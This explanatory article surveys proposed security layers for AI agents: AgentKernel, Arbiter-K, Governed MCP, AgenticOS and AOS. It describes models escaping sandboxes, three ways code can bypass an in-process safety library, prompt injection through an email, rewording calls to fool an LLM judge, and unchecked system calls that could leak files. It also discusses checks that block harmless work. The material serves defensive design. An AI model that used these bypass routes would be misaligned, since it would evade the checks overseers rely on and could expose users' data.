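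Microsoft acknowledged in its June announcement that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and gave this as a reason to develop micro-VMs. In a micro-VM, an agent that breaks the kernel it runs on still has to get through the hypervisor, the layer that separates virtual machines and has a much smaller interface to attack. MXC's micro-VM was still experimental at the October release. People who need this protection sooner can use an ordinary virtual machine or a separate computer, including a cloud PC through Windows 365, though these options may use more memory, start more slowly or require a subscription. They still have to decide which files and passwords to put there, because the agent can misuse those without escaping.

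## Would a new security layer for agents close the remaining gap?

Accounts and containers can keep an agent out of a folder, but they can't check whether the email it sends is the one the user asked for. Several research groups want to add a layer between the agent and the ordinary kernel that could make this check. The layer would track which agent is acting, where its input came from, what it has stored in memory and what it is trying to do. Every request to a model, a tool or a memory store would have to pass through it, and the kernel would enforce the layer's decisions on files, processes and network connections.

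Many agents already have safety checks, but these are often in a library inside the agent's own process. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) lists three ways code in that process can bypass the library. It can skip loading the library, replace the checking function, or change the answer from "no" to "yes" before the rest of the program reads it. None of these requires a bug in the library, so the new proposals put the checks where the agent can't reach them.

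### One request through AgentKernel

Zou and colleagues describe a design that covers the whole route from the agent's identity to the system call. Suppose a user tells an assistant at work to "share the report with the team", and the inbox also contains a stranger's email asking for a copy. In AgentKernel, the request would go like this:

1. The assistant presents an identity card that names its developer, code, operator and place of use. A central registry has signed the card, and the new layer keeps the matching private key, so the assistant can't copy it.
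2. The layer works out the assistant's permissions, which include only what the developer, the operator and the current situation all allow.
3. It labels incoming text by source, with high trust for the user's request and low trust for the stranger's email. It also searches for known attack phrases, asks a small language model whether the text is trying to manipulate the agent, and looks for gradual manipulation over the conversation.
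4. The assistant looks up the team's members in its stored memory. Each note there has its own trust and secrecy labels, and the layer marks it as data that the agent must not treat as instructions.
5. The assistant asks to run a sharing tool. Fixed rules check the tool, the file and the destination. If the case is unclear or the stakes are high, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's goal, and the layer may ask a person to confirm.
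6. A privileged program turns the decision into a list of permitted files and servers, and uses eBPF to load it into the Linux kernel before the tool starts.
7. The tool makes a system call to open the report, which is on the list. If the tool or any program it starts tried to contact an unlisted server, the layer would pause it.
8. Afterwards, the layer compares what happened with the plan. This can show, for example, that the agent claimed to have shared a file but never did.

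The kernel's list gives little protection if the tool sends the report by email. The tool connects to the same mail server whether the message is for a colleague or the stranger, so only the check in step 5 can keep the report from going to the stranger.

AgentKernel is so far only a design. Zou and colleagues report no attack rates, task results or overhead, and they have not yet verified their security arguments with a proof tool. The labels in step 4 are meant to avoid label explosion, but they depend on knowing which passages each note came from. The researchers acknowledge that hostile text could leave a note with too lenient a label.

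The permission rule also needs work. When several skills form a workflow, AgentKernel gives the workflow only the permissions that all of them share. If one skill can only read files and another can only send mail, they share none. Taken literally, the rule would stop the assistant from sharing the report.

The design assumes that the agent can reach its models, tools and storage only through the new layer. A single overlooked password or a shared service could give it another route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that the package service in the OpenAI incident let agents in separate sandboxes communicate.

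### Arbiter-K: typed instructions

*From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Arbiter-K, which translates each action an agent proposes into an instruction with a fixed type and security labels. For example, a command that reads the system's password file and uploads it becomes an "execute" instruction labelled as high confidentiality and low trustworthiness, and a rule blocks that combination.

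Arbiter-K also keeps a graph of which instructions used the results of earlier ones, and passes labels along it. If the assistant copies text from an untrusted web page into an email, Arbiter-K blocks the email until a fixed check or a person clears it.

Arbiter-K is a prototype of about 29,000 lines of Python that works with OpenClaw and Nanobot. Despite its name, it isn't part of an operating system's kernel. The researchers replayed 1,914 dangerous steps from successful attacks. OpenClaw's own rules blocked 6% of them, while OpenClaw with Arbiter-K blocked 93%. The number of harmless steps blocked also rose, from 22 to 35 out of 312. On Nanobot, the share of dangerous steps blocked rose from 1% to 94%.

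These are recorded attacks, so nobody could adapt them to Arbiter-K. The paper also gives no figures for completed tasks or added delay. A simple check of each instruction by itself also blocked 93%, so the experiment doesn't show that the graph stops more attacks. The graph may matter more for thefts like the calendar example, where each step looks harmless.

### Governed MCP: checks inside a kernel

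Son built the checks into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents run in a sandbox, and every MCP tool call passes through six checks. Five are quick rules, such as a limit on how often an agent may use a tool, and together take about 11 microseconds. For the remaining check, a language model with seven billion weights processes the call, and the system compares the model's scores for "safe" and "dangerous" as the next word. The system blocks the call if these scores put the probability of danger above 90%. If the model isn't available, the system blocks every call.

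Son also listed the routes by which an agent can reach the rest of the system:

| Route | Total | Checked | No check needed | Not yet checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available in the sandbox | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| **All routes** | **59** | **43** | **10** | **6** |

The six unchecked system calls store and retrieve data, fetch content, and send and receive messages, which is enough to leak a file. The system as a whole therefore does not yet meet Anderson's first requirement. Son withdrew an earlier claim that all 123 paths were covered.

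On 101 tool calls that Son had labelled, the system blocked 30 of 37 dangerous calls and 9 of 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it caught only 10 of the dangerous calls. On another set of 260 actions, it blocked 169 of 176 dangerous ones and none of the harmless ones, so the results depend heavily on the test. One command it missed hides every file in a website's folder by renaming it.

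The model's check took about 0.36 seconds in tests on an ordinary operating system and averaged 2.6 seconds in Anima OS, though with different prompts. Son did not measure how many whole tasks agents completed. Anima OS also doesn't yet verify the model's weight file, so anyone who can replace that file can replace the model that does the checking.

### AgenticOS: authority from a declared task

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking ordinary system calls away from agents. Each agent would need a manifest listing the documents it may read, where it may send results and which actions require a person's approval. A build tool would then create an environment with only the functions the manifest requires.

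For the report, the agent's functions might be `ReadDeclaredDoc`, limited to one file, and `SendMessage`, limited to the team's channel. The agent would have no function for opening another file or connecting to a server, so it could not carry out an injected instruction to do either. A gateway outside the agent's environment would hold the passwords and send the message.

AgenticOS is a concept without a prototype or measurements. Existing programs would not run in it unmodified, and a single call might pass through several layers, which would slow it down. The paper also describes the agent submitting its own manifest, but assumes that manifests come from trusted managers. Someone would have to write or approve a manifest for each new kind of task.

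*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) likewise separates the part that decides what an agent may do from the part that coordinates its work, and keeps Linux or Windows underneath. Sharma and Shah present the design as a reference architecture and do not claim it outperforms other systems.

### Turning "share the report with the team" into a policy

All these systems need precise rules. Suppose the report's folder contains a PDF of the report and a spreadsheet of the salaries behind it. Five colleagues work on the project, but the team's mailing list also includes two outside contractors. A model that had to write a policy for the user's request could reasonably produce either of these:

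| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant may share | The PDF | Anything in the report's folder |
| Who may receive it | The five colleagues | Everyone on the mailing list |
| PDF to the stranger | Refused | Refused |
| PDF to a contractor who helped write it | Refused | Allowed |
| Salary spreadsheet to a contractor | Refused | Allowed |

Both policies fit the request's wording, and both stop the stranger. Policy B could leak salaries, while policy A could leave out somebody who needs the report. Which one the user would prefer isn't clear from the request.

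*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines what a correct translation would require. The formal policy *P* and the original wording *N* must agree about every action *a* in every state *s* that the system can reach:

*P* allows *a* in *s* ⇔ *N* allows *a* in *s*

A program can work out the left side, but the right side has no definite answer when the action is "send the PDF to a contractor". The paper concludes that any automatic check of whether the two sides agree will be probabilistic. Restricting how people phrase requests might make the check more reliable, but how to do that is an open problem.

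Among existing tools, *DRIFT* (2025) has a language model list the minimum set of functions the task needs, with conditions on their inputs. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) has a model repeatedly draft rules in the policy language Cedar while a critic looks for faults. On a benchmark for medical agents, these rules covered substantially more of the written requirements than earlier hand-coded ones. The model works from agents' prompts, policy documents and tool descriptions, which usually contain more detail than a one-line request. But tool descriptions are a risky source of rules, as the WhatsApp attack showed.

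Other tools add a proof. *VeriGuard* (2025) generates a policy as a program, along with conditions the program must satisfy, and then verifies that it does. But the conditions also come from the request, so if the model takes "team" to mean the mailing list in both the policy and the conditions, the proof succeeds and the contractors can still get the salaries.

*ActGov* (2026) uses a solver to search for any case in which a new policy would break a fixed rule, such as a ban on network actions that stem from untrusted content. It deploys the policy only if the solver proves that none exists. Policy B would pass this test because the sharing stems from the user's request. The test is still useful for rejecting policies that would be dangerous whatever the user meant.

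It may be simpler to ask the user. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest assistants that talk to users about gaps in their requests. Here the assistant could ask, "Should the two contractors get it too?" The system could also start with policy A and ask only if the agent tries to go beyond it. That works because policy B allows everything that policy A does. If the folder held two versions of the report, neither choice would be narrower than the other, and the system would have to ask at the start.

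There may be few such questions. The policies in *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) restrict things like tools, recipients and destinations, and leave the agent to decide how to do the task.

### A second model as the judge

A developer could use a second model, instead of a precise policy, to decide whether each action fits the request. A model can account for circumstances that no rule covers, which is probably why Son's system caught three times as many dangerous calls with its model as without it.

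The disadvantage is that nobody can predict the model's decisions. With a rule such as "the recipient must be one of these five people", anyone can work out the answer for any address. A model has no such specification, so its reliability can only be measured as a rate on a particular test. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore calls a model in this role a probabilistic reference monitor.

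Making the model's output repeatable doesn't solve this. Son's judge compares two scores without choosing words at random, so the same call should always get the same answer. But a reworded call might get a different one, so attackers can search for wording that works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which combining separately developed attacks on an agent's model and its guard got past both.

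If an attacker fools the model that judges an agent's actions, the consequences depend on what that model can authorise. In Governed MCP, the model can block a call but can't permit one that a fixed rule forbids, so the fixed rules still apply even if it is fooled, though they were weak in Son's test. In AgentKernel, the fixed rules pass unclear cases to a model, so an attacker who fools it could get those actions approved. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this puts language models inside the trusted computing base, and ask whether fixed rules could replace the model that judges actions.

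Sharma and Shah keep models outside the trusted computing base, but they accept that some policies will need a model to classify data. A rule against sending sensitive data would then reliably block data the model marks as sensitive, but would let through any sensitive data the model misses.

### Where should the checks run?

A developer could run the checks as a separate service on an existing operating system, and use the system's network and file controls to force every tool call through that service. Son's criticism of libraries doesn't apply, because a service running under another account has its own memory, which the agent can't change. Sharma and Shah point out that this approach works on Linux and Windows and is easier to update than a kernel. But the agent may still find a connection or password that bypasses the service.

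Checks inside the kernel are harder to bypass and can detect what a tool actually does. But a flaw in kernel code can expose the whole machine, and Anima OS's kernel already has about 194,000 lines to verify. The part that interprets a request only needs to be out of the agent's reach, so it can run as an ordinary service while the kernel enforces a simple list of files and servers.

AgenticOS would also shrink the kernel until it only allocates memory, shares out processor time and measures the software it loads. The paper cites seL4, a small kernel with isolation that researchers have proved correct, as evidence that this is possible. But the code that decides whether a message fits the manifest would move to another component, which Zhao and colleagues admit is more complex. If that component made a mistake, the report could still go to the wrong person, even if a perfect kernel kept agents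 out of each other's memory.

Narrower agents avoid much of the difficulty. If an agent can only share finished documents with a project's members, its developer can write the policy in advance, just as for an ordinary mail program. Sharma and Shah suggest levels of autonomy, from read-only access, through small reversible changes, to high-impact actions that need approval.

This approach is less flexible, because a user who wants the report summarised, translated and sent might need three agents. Hostile text could also pass from one agent to the next. The sharing agent still couldn't send anything outside the project, but it could send colleagues a misleading summary. For routine work, this approach seems the best option available now because it doesn't require a new operating system or a new policy for each request.

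### Does the extra code create new weaknesses?

AgentKernel would add a registry, a local service, three interfaces and several language models to the software that people have to trust. Someone who stole the registry's signing key could forge the identity of any agent. The program that loads rules into the kernel needs high privileges, so a flaw in it could do more damage than the attacks it prevents.

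Zou and colleagues answer that an agent can reach the new code only through the narrow interfaces for models, tools and storage, and that an attacker would have to defeat several different checks. They concede that the checks share labels, so an early mistake can cause errors in later checks.

A stronger answer is to build the layer so that it can only take permissions away. If it runs without special privileges and the kernel keeps making its usual checks, a bug in the layer could block legitimate work or miss an attack, but it could not give an agent access to a file that the kernel would have refused to open. A gateway that holds the user's passwords can't meet this condition, so it needs the closest scrutiny.

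### How much useful work would strict rules block?

Small error rates add up over the steps of a task. The table uses the test results above to estimate how often a task with five harmless steps would finish without a mistaken refusal if errors were independent.

| System | Harmless steps blocked | Tasks with no mistaken refusal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw alone | 7% | 69% |
| OpenClaw with Arbiter-K | 11% | 55% |
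| Governed MCP, on the 101 tool calls | 14% | 47% |

Real errors aren't independent. Wen and colleagues found that Arbiter-K's additional mistakes were concentrated in calendar changes, messages to outsiders and work passed between sessions. An office assistant would therefore probably do worse than the table suggests, and an agent that only reads documents would do better.

After a refusal, Arbiter-K sends the agent an explanation of about 250 to 300 tokens so that it can try another way without starting the task again. The researchers did not measure how often the agent then succeeded. Agents may run into fewer refusals if they know the rules in advance, as Prudentia does.

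Zou and colleagues argue that reliable limits would let agents do more. A company that now forbids an agent to send any email might allow it if the system could guarantee that no message left the company. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it with AgentKernel. A fair test would compare how many tasks agents complete with the new layer and with companies' current restrictions, at the same level of security.
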